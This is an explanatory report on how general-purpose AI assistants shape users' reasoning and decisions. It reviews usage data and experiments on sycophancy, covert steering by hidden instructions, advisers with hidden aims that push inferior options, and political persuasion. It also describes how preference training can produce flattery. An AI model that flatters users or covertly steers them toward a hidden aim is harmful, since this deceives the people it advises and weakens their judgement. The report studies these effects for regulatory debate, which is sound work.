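# Regulating general-purpose AI assistants' influence on human reasoning and decisions

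## What are general-purpose AI assistants, and how can they influence judgement?

A general-purpose AI assistant is a conversational AI system that a company offers to the public for almost any task. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A person types or speaks a request in ordinary language, the assistant replies, and the person can question the reply, add detail or change the subject. People use the same system to draft a complaint to a landlord, make sense of a blood test and compare two pension plans. They also act on the replies, which gives the assistants influence. Influence here means any change in what a person believes, decides or does that results from using an assistant, whether or not anyone intended the change and whether the answer was right or wrong. Researchers at Google DeepMind discussed this influence in a 2024 paper on the ethics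 of advanced assistants, when far fewer people used them.

A general-purpose AI assistant runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train one in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's billions of numerical weights until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights again so that the model produces replies that count as good. Neither stage guarantees that what the model writes is true. A hallucination is a plausible statement by an AI model that is false or has no basis in its sources, and it usually reads as smoothly as the true statements around it.

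A classic search engine returns a list of pages written by other people for the reader to choose from. An assistant composes a single answer and tailors it to what the user has disclosed. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish requests for information, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, which should get the same answer for everyone, from requests for practical guidance, such as a training plan, where the answer should depend on who is asking. The distinction between assistants and search engines is becoming less clear. Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, put ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's in November 2026, though according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, the company has not explained how it made the comparison.

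The maker of a single-purpose tool, such as a mortgage calculator, knows what people will ask of it and can test the answers before release, but nobody can list in advance everything people will ask a general-purpose assistant. Companion apps offer a continuing relationship with an artificial character. Some people use general-purpose assistants this way, but few messages are of this kind. Chatterji and colleagues classed 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as concerning relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play.

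### How many people use assistants, and for what

By late September 2026 OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. In July 2025 the figure was 700 million, about a tenth of the world's adults. Gemini has passed 1 billion monthly users by Alphabet's count, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Anthropic publishes no total for Claude, but the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that it had 245 million monthly users in May 2026.

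These numbers can't meaningfully be added up, because many people use more than one assistant, some have more than one account, and the companies count users differently. For example, Google announced 900 million monthly Gemini users for May 2026, while Sensor Tower, which applied the same method to every app, estimated 662 million. Even on the lower estimates, the largest assistants have hundreds of millions of users.

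How much of this use bears on decisions depends heavily on which messages are counted. Chatterji and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025. They classified 49% as "Asking", which covers requests for information or advice that would leave the user better informed or help with a decision. Another 40% were "Doing", requests for a piece of work such as an email or code, and the rest expressed views or feelings. By late June 2025, Asking had risen to 51.6% of messages, or over 1.3 billion a day at that month's volume of 2.6 billion. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Asking is still the largest category outside work, while people at work are more than twice as likely to ask for a finished task.

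Asking is a broad category, however, that includes both "Who was president after Lincoln?" and questions about choosing a health plan. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a much narrower one, counting only conversations where people ask what they themselves should do. These made up about 6% of a sample of some 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Of these requests for guidance, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% work and careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. So perhaps one Claude conversation in sixty was a request for personal guidance about work or careers. The share of conversations that seek advice lies somewhere between 6% and half, though the two companies' users also differ.

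People also tend to lean on an assistant more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. (The second figure is a running total, so it could only go up.)

### Five routes of influence: a job offer

Suppose Ruth, a bookkeeper at a furniture maker in Leeds, has a job offer from a young software company in Bristol. The job pays £6,000 a year more and comes with share options. Her father, who lives ten minutes from her, is unwell. She types the terms into an assistant, adds that she is bored where she is, and asks whether to accept.

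The reply begins with facts about rents in Bristol, the tax on share options, and how often young companies fail. Ruth knew little of this, and any of it may be a hallucination. If she reads that her options become hers after one year, but the contract sets four, she will misjudge what the offer is worth. True facts also influence her, as does the choice of which ones to include. A paragraph on how often start-ups fail that omits what their early employees go on to earn sways her decision even if everything in it is true.

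The reply then presents only two options, accepting the job offer or refusing it. Ruth could also ask for a later start date, propose working from Leeds three days a week, or show the offer to her present employer and ask for a rise. She may never think of these alternatives, and rereading the reply carefully will not help because it doesn't mention them.

The assistant also recommends that, on balance, Ruth accept. She asked for a recommendation, and a reply without one might have been less useful to her. But money, boredom and a sick father have no common unit, so any recommendation depends on how much weight each is given, and the assistant does not state the weights. Ruth may take the recommendation for the result of an analysis when it rests on a ranking of values that may not be hers.

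Tone also has some influence. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with and validate users even when they are wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a reply that calls quitting a job tomorrow, with no plan, the right decision. Ruth mentioned that she was bored, and a sycophantic reply would present her boredom as a reason to leave. How confident a reply sounds also matters, whether or not it agrees with the user. "Clearly accept" and "it is close, but accept" make the same recommendation but will probably have different effects. *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), by Behavioural Insights Ltd, a British consultancy that applies psychology to policy, adds that people tend to stop searching once an answer looks plausible, and that fluent text gives an illusion of authority.

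Sycophancy can arise from training even if no developer wants it. In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model to those choices so that it can grade new replies, then train the assistant to produce replies that get high grades. If two replies to Ruth are equally sound, one warm about her plan and one cool, and raters pick the warm one 55 times in 100, the grading model will score warmth a little higher. Training on millions of grades can then turn that small preference into a settled habit. This can happen even when raters are neither vain nor careless, because the reply people prefer is sometimes not the one with the best advice.

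Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Its classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 18% of those where the user pushed back against Claude's answer. The company suspects that Claude has a harder time staying neutral because it is trained to be helpful and empathetic and gets only one side of a story. The classifier was another Claude model, and it may have misjudged some conversations.

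Finally, the assistant lets Ruth skip some of the thinking. This is cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an outside aid instead of doing it oneself. Behavioural Insights Ltd recalls an early worry about it, Socrates' fear in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would implant forgetfulness. Writing a shopping list is harmless offloading, but a decision like Ruth's is a less comfortable case, because weighing things up is partly how people find out what they want. Had she spent an evening with pen and paper, she might have noticed that every list she wrote began with her father. If the assistant spares her that evening, she loses that chance to learn what matters to her, even if it recommends exactly what she would have chosen anyway. She could instead ask it for questions to think over. Behavioural Insights Ltd argues that systems which prompt reflection can extend a person's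 thinking, while confident answers that come without effort invite offloading.

### Error, manipulation and judgement calls

Public argument about assistants often runs together three problems that call for different remedies.

Some answers are wrong, such as the date on which Ruth's share options become hers. Accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance. The obvious remedy is verification, which means checking the answer against another source, here the contract, though a check may still miss the error. If Ruth distrusted everything, she would reject correct figures too. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

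Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their deliberation. Suppose that the Bristol company had paid for favourable treatment, and that the reply, without disclosing this, played on Ruth's fear of being left behind at thirty-eight. Every statement in it might still be true. *Why we turn to AI systems*, a 2026 paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers a useful test. CFG accepts that outside influence is a normal part of human development. It asks whether a person could in principle be aware of the influence, evaluate it against their own goals and contest it, and whether the system uses information about their weaknesses to bypass deliberation. The undisclosed payment fails the awareness condition. An advantage of the test is that nobody has to prove what a company intended. Its weakness is the phrase "in principle", since Ruth could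 in principle notice a great deal that she will miss on a Thursday night with an answer due on Friday.

The remaining case is a reply that is true, lists every option and has no paid influence behind it, but still leans towards accepting. Ruth's choice is a judgement call, meaning that the evidence allows more than one defensible answer. No fact can settle it, so verification gets her a second opinion at best. If she follows the lean, she has not over-relied on the assistant, because over-reliance requires a wrong answer and there isn't one. For the same reason, the notion of appropriate reliance gives her no guidance.

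One can reasonably argue that the lean is not a problem, because all advice leans and people ask for it because they want help deciding. The fair comparison is with what Ruth would otherwise have done. She might have rung a brother with his own bias towards leaving Leeds, or asked nobody. Anthropic found that some users had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. It concedes that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead.

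The reason for concern is scale. The brother's views reach a few relatives, who know him and discount them accordingly. A slight bias in a widely used model, such as towards taking risks or moving for money, could recur in its replies to a great many people in Ruth's position. Each of them sees only one conversation, which makes it very hard to tell whether the advice reflects the model's bias or the merits of the case.

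### The regulatory question

People disagree about which of these influences, if any, should be limited, and by whom. Companies usually address plain errors with a short notice that the assistant can make mistakes, which helps, if at all, only when the user has something to check. Most laws on influence address manipulation. Judgement calls are harder to regulate, because a rule against undue influence on Ruth would need a standard for a balanced answer to her question, and whoever wrote that standard would gain a say in how millions of people get advice on work, medicine and politics. Some therefore want to govern assistants as cognitive interfaces, systems through which people do their thinking, and to regulate their design instead of their answers. Others would leave the matter to users, who are adults and can stop using the assistant. But a model's lean currently comes largely from choices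 that a handful of companies make when they train their assistants.

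## How much do assistants change what people conclude and decide?

Ruth's assistant leaned towards her accepting the Bristol job. If she accepts it, nobody can tell from the conversation whether the lean changed her decision. She may have been about to accept anyway, or she and the assistant may both have responded to the same good reasons. To measure influence, researchers have to randomly vary what an assistant does and compare what people conclude. Several teams have done this and found effects ranging from very large to barely detectable. The size of the effect depends largely on whether the person came to the assistant with the question or the assistant had to bring the subject up.

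### An agent that leans at random

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026) reports the experiment closest to Ruth's case. The researchers gave 50 professional analysts about an hour's work for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for farms. The analysts, all experienced in causal inference (the branch of statistics concerned with what caused what), had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend rolling it out or discontinuing it. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and data analysis, which writes and runs the code and discusses the results. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that in such work the agent does the calculating while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

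*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions in the analysis, each with two defensible options. The analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms by adjusting for their differences or by looking at how each group changed over time. They could assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. The recommendation was a fifth decision. For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A hidden instruction told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it. None of the participants knew or guessed that the agent had been told to favour particular options.

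Setting the agent's lean by coin flip separates influence from accuracy. In ordinary use, following advice is often sensible, and an adviser and a user may agree because both are right. Here the lean carried no information about which option was better. Suppose 80% of analysts prefer yield per hectare, the other 20% prefer cost, and all of them ignore the agent. Half the analysts get an agent that favours yield per hectare, and 80% of that half will match it. The other half get an agent that favours cost, and only 20% will match it. The average match rate is 50% whatever the analysts prefer, so anything above that is influence. It can't be called over-reliance, because neither option was wrong.

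The analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time; that is, they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Some of this was ordinary persuasion. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, analysts who had taken a side before the agent disagreed with them switched 60% of the time. But in 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken any position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no view yet and accepted the first reasonable one they saw. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open how much of the effect was persuasion and how much was going along with the agent, but a client who reads the finished report gets the same analysis either way.

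The effect on the recommendation itself was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069), although the test was weak, with only one decision from each of 50 people. The agent's leans on the four earlier decisions mattered more than that figure suggests. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from those leans alone, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. For example, a service that persuades farmers to buy more fertiliser may raise the yield per hectare but lower the yield per pound spent, so whether it looks successful depends largely on the choice of measure.

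The participants' own accounts showed little of this influence. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Most recalled their decisions accurately, so they had not forgotten what happened. This is not necessarily concealment or self-deception. An analyst explaining why she used yield per hectare will naturally talk about hectares, and people do the same with arguments they have picked up from colleagues. Still, surveys that ask people how much an AI influenced them will probably miss a lot of its influence.

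The trial was limited to one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Neither experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect, but with 50 people, the trial could have detected only a very strong protective factor.

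The most serious objection is that ordinary assistants are not instructed to argue one side. However, KIberblick also reports a check in which the agent was not told to favor any option, and it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An agent without the hidden instruction therefore still favors some options, though the trial does not show whether it would argue for them as hard.

### Giving up "I don't know"

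Many questions people bring to an assistant have a right answer, and a person who doesn't know it can say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI will supply an answer. Its five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and a randomly chosen group also had access to answers from a language model.

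The researchers designed the questions so that the AI would get them wrong. They asked about details too minor to appear much in online text, and they used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered almost all of the questions incorrectly. Stronger models often got most of them right, though every one tested missed the hardest question. The experiments therefore show what people do when the assistant available to them gives wrong answers, but don't measure how often assistants make mistakes.

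In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those with AI available declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The remaining experiments added money, with some participants gaining 10 cents for each correct answer, losing 10 cents for each wrong one and getting nothing for declining. In the third of these experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

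| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, AI on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, AI on request | Yes, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
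| Study 4, AI shown automatically | Yes, with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. So besides filling gaps, the AI must have led some participants to drop answers that they would have got right. People with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, average confidence without pay was 75.9 out of 100 for those with AI and 29.6 for those without it.

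Payment helped somewhat. In Study 3 it reduced how often people consulted the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 times out of six, and their accuracy rose. Payment had a similar effect on people's willingness to decline with or without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken this effect. But a large gap remained between paid participants with and without AI. The Study 3 averages imply that those with AI lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, while those without it lost about 3 cents.

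Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. The participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model, and someone who has found assistants reliable on film trivia has decent grounds for trusting one again. The paper makes a stronger case about the size of the response. Caution nearly disappeared, and a financial penalty for errors restored only a little of it. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the AI is usually right, in which case doing so would often be good. The researchers also did not record whether participants checked the answers elsewhere.

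### Flattering advice and hidden aims

In a personal quarrel there may be no fact to get wrong, and the concern is that the assistant will side with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) compared people who got advice on a personal conflict from a sycophantic model with people who got it from a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic advice made people significantly less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. The paper concludes that people in general are susceptible, not only those who are vulnerable or new to the technology.

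Cheng and colleagues measured intentions here, and someone who feels disinclined to apologise may still do so a few days later. Less willingness to make peace is also not always a worse result, since some people who ask about a conflict are in the right. The problem is that sycophantic advice would encourage people whether or not they are in the right.

The participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of the quality of such advice, and a poor signal for training an assistant.

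People also remained largely satisfied in an experiment where some of the advice was deliberately bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the study, which Sabour, Liu and colleagues published in September 2026. They gave 233 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, including one designed to be best. Participants rated the options before and after consulting one of three AI advisers. One adviser was neutral, one had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and one had the same hidden aim and a set of established influence tactics.

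The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that a person would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. At least three-quarters of participants in every comparison still called these advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% did so, against 97.5% for the neutral adviser, so people sensed some difference, but not nearly enough to protect them.

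This is manipulation in the strict sense, because the advisers concealed their aims. But the decisions were hypothetical, and people may well take more care when choosing a fitness tracker they will pay for.

### Politics: one conversation and eight weeks

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments on political persuasion, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's persuasive effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual and using a bigger model mattered less. The effective methods worked mainly by making the model give more information. They also made its claims less accurate, according to a check of 466,769 claims.

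Models from different companies also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, which argued about the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

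In almost all experiments of this kind, paid participants discuss a chosen political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The results therefore cannot show how often an assistant changes people's minds when they use it for their own purposes.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant with web search, voice and file upload, and let registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for another eight weeks. The first group kept the ordinary assistant. The second got a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The third kept the ordinary assistant and,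 at the end, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a referendum. The open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes and the secret campaign 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

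One cause was that the assistant had few opportunities to raise the subject. The secret version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings. But lack of opportunity is not the full explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 after the researchers adjusted for whether people had received any of the arguments. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their opinions shifted no more. Passing mentions are also a weak form of persuasion, and the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open exchange.

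Timing probably also accounts for part of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while most people in the secret group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier, if ever. Among those who had an opening within a day of the final survey, the effect was about 0.1, though the researchers warn against treating that comparison as causal. Some effects last. In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that was randomly assigned either to present a more positive view of it or to set out the pros and cons evenly. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

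Users of the secret version were also more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although their trust in it and their actual use did not measurably change. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people effectively without being detected just by changing an assistant's instructions. They chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so the effects would probably be smaller in a heated election. However, a company could do more than they did, for instance by retraining the model, and the participants knew they were in a study.

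The secret version had to introduce a subject that the user had not raised, so 0.034 should not be taken as the general size of assistants' influence. Ruth raises the job offer herself, wants a recommendation and reads the whole reply, so her situation is much closer to the analysts'. Conversations like hers are also more common than political ones. Anthropic classed about 6% of Claude conversations as requests for personal guidance, while Velez and colleagues cite its finding that about 0.5% of American conversations in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting.

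### Where assistants improve judgement

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than their own open conversation had on views on basic income. An early trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, published in 2024, reported that the reduction was durable. Boissin and colleagues later found that such conversations work even when people believe they are talking to a human, which suggests that the arguments persuade people, rather than any special authority of the machine. In these trials, though, researchers chose the target and knew that the belief was false. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues show that persuasiveness and accuracy can diverge when somebody optimises for persuasion.

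Assistants can also prevent errors. The farming cooperative trial, which gave striking evidence of influence, also gave some of the better evidence of benefit. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Only 11 people worked without AI, so the exact size of the difference is unreliable, but a gap that wide is hard to dismiss. A client might reasonably prefer a sound analysis that leans toward the agent's view to an independent one with a bug in it.

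How people use an assistant also matters. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals with varying data science experience worked on the same hiring assessment with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's output closely, and they finished less. The study cannot show that delegation caused the invalid work, because participants chose how much to delegate and those who understood the task least may have had the most reason to do so.

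Evidence from ordinary use is mostly reassuring. Anthropic looked for signs that Claude had distorted users' beliefs, values or actions in about 1.5 million conversations, and judged its influence helpful in the vast majority of cases. Tech Digest reports that the analysis found signs of distorted beliefs in one in 1,300 conversations and of distorted actions in one in 6,000, or about 770 and 170 cases per million. But the method can only find distortion that is visible in a transcript. The agent in the cooperative trial made honest arguments for defensible options, and someone reading any single conversation would most likely have seen good service.

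### Skill and persistence after the help ends

An assistant may improve people's results while they use it but leave them less able to work without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the group that had worked alone. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

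That experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying answers. In the second experiment they used a test taken beforehand instead, and the difference shrank. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, which was still a statistically significant difference. The skip rates of 10% and 7% were not significantly different. So the evidence that people do worse straight after losing the assistant is fairly good, but the evidence that they give up more easily is weaker. The third experiment tested reading comprehension instead of fractions, and Liu and colleagues report the same overall pattern.

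How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems unaided. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. These groups had done equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, so differences in motivation could explain some of the result.

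A lack of practice could explain these results. The group without AI had just practised a dozen problems, and people who copied answers had not. On that view, the assistant did not damage anyone's ability but took the place of practice, which would still matter a good deal for a student or trainee. The session lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the final problems came immediately afterwards. Nobody checked whether the difference lasted until the next day.

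Longer studies exist, mainly in education. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A tutoring version partly prevented this. They also cite Barcaui, who found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework done with AI. Technical AI research has clearly paid the subject little attention. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, none of them on loss of skill. A keyword search will miss some papers, and psychologists and education researchers publish elsewhere.

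### Months of ordinary use

The largest gap in this evidence concerns long-term effects. Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less. The field experiment on basic income ran for eight weeks after a month of familiarisation, but it paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and tracked their views on only one policy. None of these experiments followed people for months as they used an assistant however they liked, to see which jobs they took, which treatments they chose or which quarrels they resolved.

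Repetition might strengthen or weaken the short-term effects, so they can't simply be multiplied by the number of conversations. They might grow because people come to trust what they use. In the four weeks before Velez and colleagues introduced any arguments about basic income, participants' average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The effects might also shrink as people learn where an assistant goes wrong or hear the other side from friends and newspapers. The weekly surveys in the field experiment showed no clear sign that the effect was building up, but participants' exposure was so small that this is weak evidence either way.

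A trial that could answer this question would be hard to run. Researchers would have to bias an assistant in different directions for different people, who would rely on it for real decisions without knowing which way it leaned. Few ethics committees would readily allow that for medical or financial advice. It would also be hard to keep a comparison group from using any assistant when free ones are so easy to get. Companies could more easily compare versions of their own products and follow users for a year, but they would see only the conversations, not what people did afterward.

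Even a long trial would need to compare the effect of an assistant's lean with that of the friend, relative or professional whom the person would otherwise have asked. None of the experiments described here made that comparison. The coin flip shows how far an agent can move an analyst, but not whether a colleague with a strong opinion would have moved her just as far.

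## Should assistants be treated as cognitive interfaces?

A colleague with strong opinions might have moved one analyst as far as the agent did. But she would not also be advising thousands of other analysts. That difference in scale is one reason why several writers argue that assistants need a different kind of regulation. They see an assistant as a cognitive interface, a system through which a person frames questions, weighs evidence and reaches decisions, so that its design affects the thinking itself. No single author makes the whole case, but their claims fit together into one argument:

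1. People reason through assistants and do not merely look things up in them.
2. An assistant's design therefore affects their reasoning.
3. A few assistants serve very many people.
4. Users cannot easily see the influence.
5. So rules about content and accuracy miss part of what matters.

### How well the premises hold

Two articles published by the World Economic Forum in March 2026 start from the first premise. Both present their writers' views, not the Forum's. Pramod's *Why governing AI means governing cognition* describes using language models as "delegated cognition", in which people hand certain kinds of mental effort to automated systems. Shafiabady's *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience* argues that for many people these models are now the first interpreter of reality, and that governments should treat AI as cognitive infrastructure and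 not merely as software. Comparing AI to infrastructure implies that a system's faults become a public matter when enough people depend on it, even if every user chose it freely.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) go further in *AI as Part of Self*, describing a progression in which AI is first a tool, then a social agent, and finally part of the user's self. They argue that safety must come from designing the person and the AI as one system. They concede that nobody has directly validated this framework and that how to measure its main concepts is still an open problem.

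A person who asks an assistant whether to take a job in Bristol is reasoning with its help. If the same person asks what time the Bristol train leaves, they are looking something up. An assistant is therefore a cognitive interface in some conversations but not in others, and the label describes a way of using the product more than the product itself.

The second premise has the best evidence. In the farming cooperative trial, the researchers changed only a hidden instruction, which is a design choice, and the analysts' decisions changed with it. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) offers a distinction that helps explain why. One person may carry out a step of the thinking while another party steers it by setting the goal, the criteria, the next step or when to stop. An analyst who decides to measure yield per hectare is still steering, even if the agent runs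 every calculation. If she accepts the agent's measure instead, she gives away more of the decision, even if she does all the calculations herself.

Smaller features can also steer users. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* lists suggested prompts, autocomplete and recommended follow-up questions. These save effort, but they also structure the conversation. If Ruth sees a button under the assistant's answer for drafting her resignation letter, she is probably a little less likely to ask about working from Leeds.

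Few people dispute the third premise, given how many users the largest assistants have. Radsch (2026) adds in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* that the handful of companies setting the defaults have no legal duty of loyalty to their users.

The fourth premise is harder to assess. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) describe how influence could build up unnoticed. A person's existing beliefs affect what they ask, the assistant tailors its reply to them, and they leave some of the judging of that reply to the assistant. Over many exchanges, the person considers fewer alternatives and becomes more confident without having learned anything new. This is a framework, not a finding, and the cooperative trial gives the premise firmer support because few of its analysts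 mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

Knowing that an assistant is inclined towards one view may not be enough if the user is wrong about which view it is. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's prior belief may differ from the one a user expects it to hold. A doctor who thinks an agent is sceptical about a new drug will take a favourable report from it as strong evidence. If the agent was already inclined towards the drug, the report deserves much less weight.

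However, people do notice some influence. Users of the assistant that secretly argued about basic income were more likely to call it biased. The premise is therefore most plausible for honest, helpful-looking advice on a question the user raised, and less plausible for an assistant that keeps changing the subject.

If the premises hold, existing rules miss some of an assistant's influence, at least on judgement calls. A regulator could check every statement in the reply Ruth received, find no error, and still not know how far it tilted her decision. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues similarly think that accurate answers alone will not resolve drift. Pramod adds that the European Union wrote its data protection law and AI Act in response to data practices and identifiable harms, without systems of this kind in mind. But even if existing rules miss this influence, another rule might not catch it,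 and a regulator might not handle it better than users do.

### What cognitive integrity would protect

The Centre for Future Generations suggests that such a rule should protect cognitive integrity, its term for the capacity to think, decide and act autonomously. Its *Why we turn to AI systems and why cognitive integrity is at stake* says this covers attention, decision-making, critical thinking and emotional regulation, along with the ability to act on one's own goals instead of being steered by external systems.

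CFG prefers this standard to mental health, the usual one in policy debates, for two reasons. Regulators who rely on diagnoses have to wait until people are ill, perhaps years after the cause began. And because depression and anxiety have many causes, a company can always point to another one. Under CFG's standard, a regulator would have to prove only that a specific feature works on a known risk pathway, not that the product caused a condition. For sycophancy, it might be enough to show that flattering advice makes people less willing to repair conflicts, as Cheng and colleagues found, without showing that it ended a particular friendship.

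This lower burden of proof is useful where harm is gradual and spread over many people. But it could also let a regulator restrict a feature that affects some mental process and makes no one's life worse. A spelling checker, for example, probably reduces practice at spelling, but few people would want the state to intervene.

The phrase "one's own goals" is also hard to apply in cases like Ruth's. She went to the assistant partly because she did not know what she wanted. One reply might help her discover that her father matters more to her than the money, while another might give her that idea. The two replies could read much the same, and she might endorse either afterwards. Cognitive integrity gives a reason to care about the difference, but it does not provide a way to detect it.

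### The extended mind thesis

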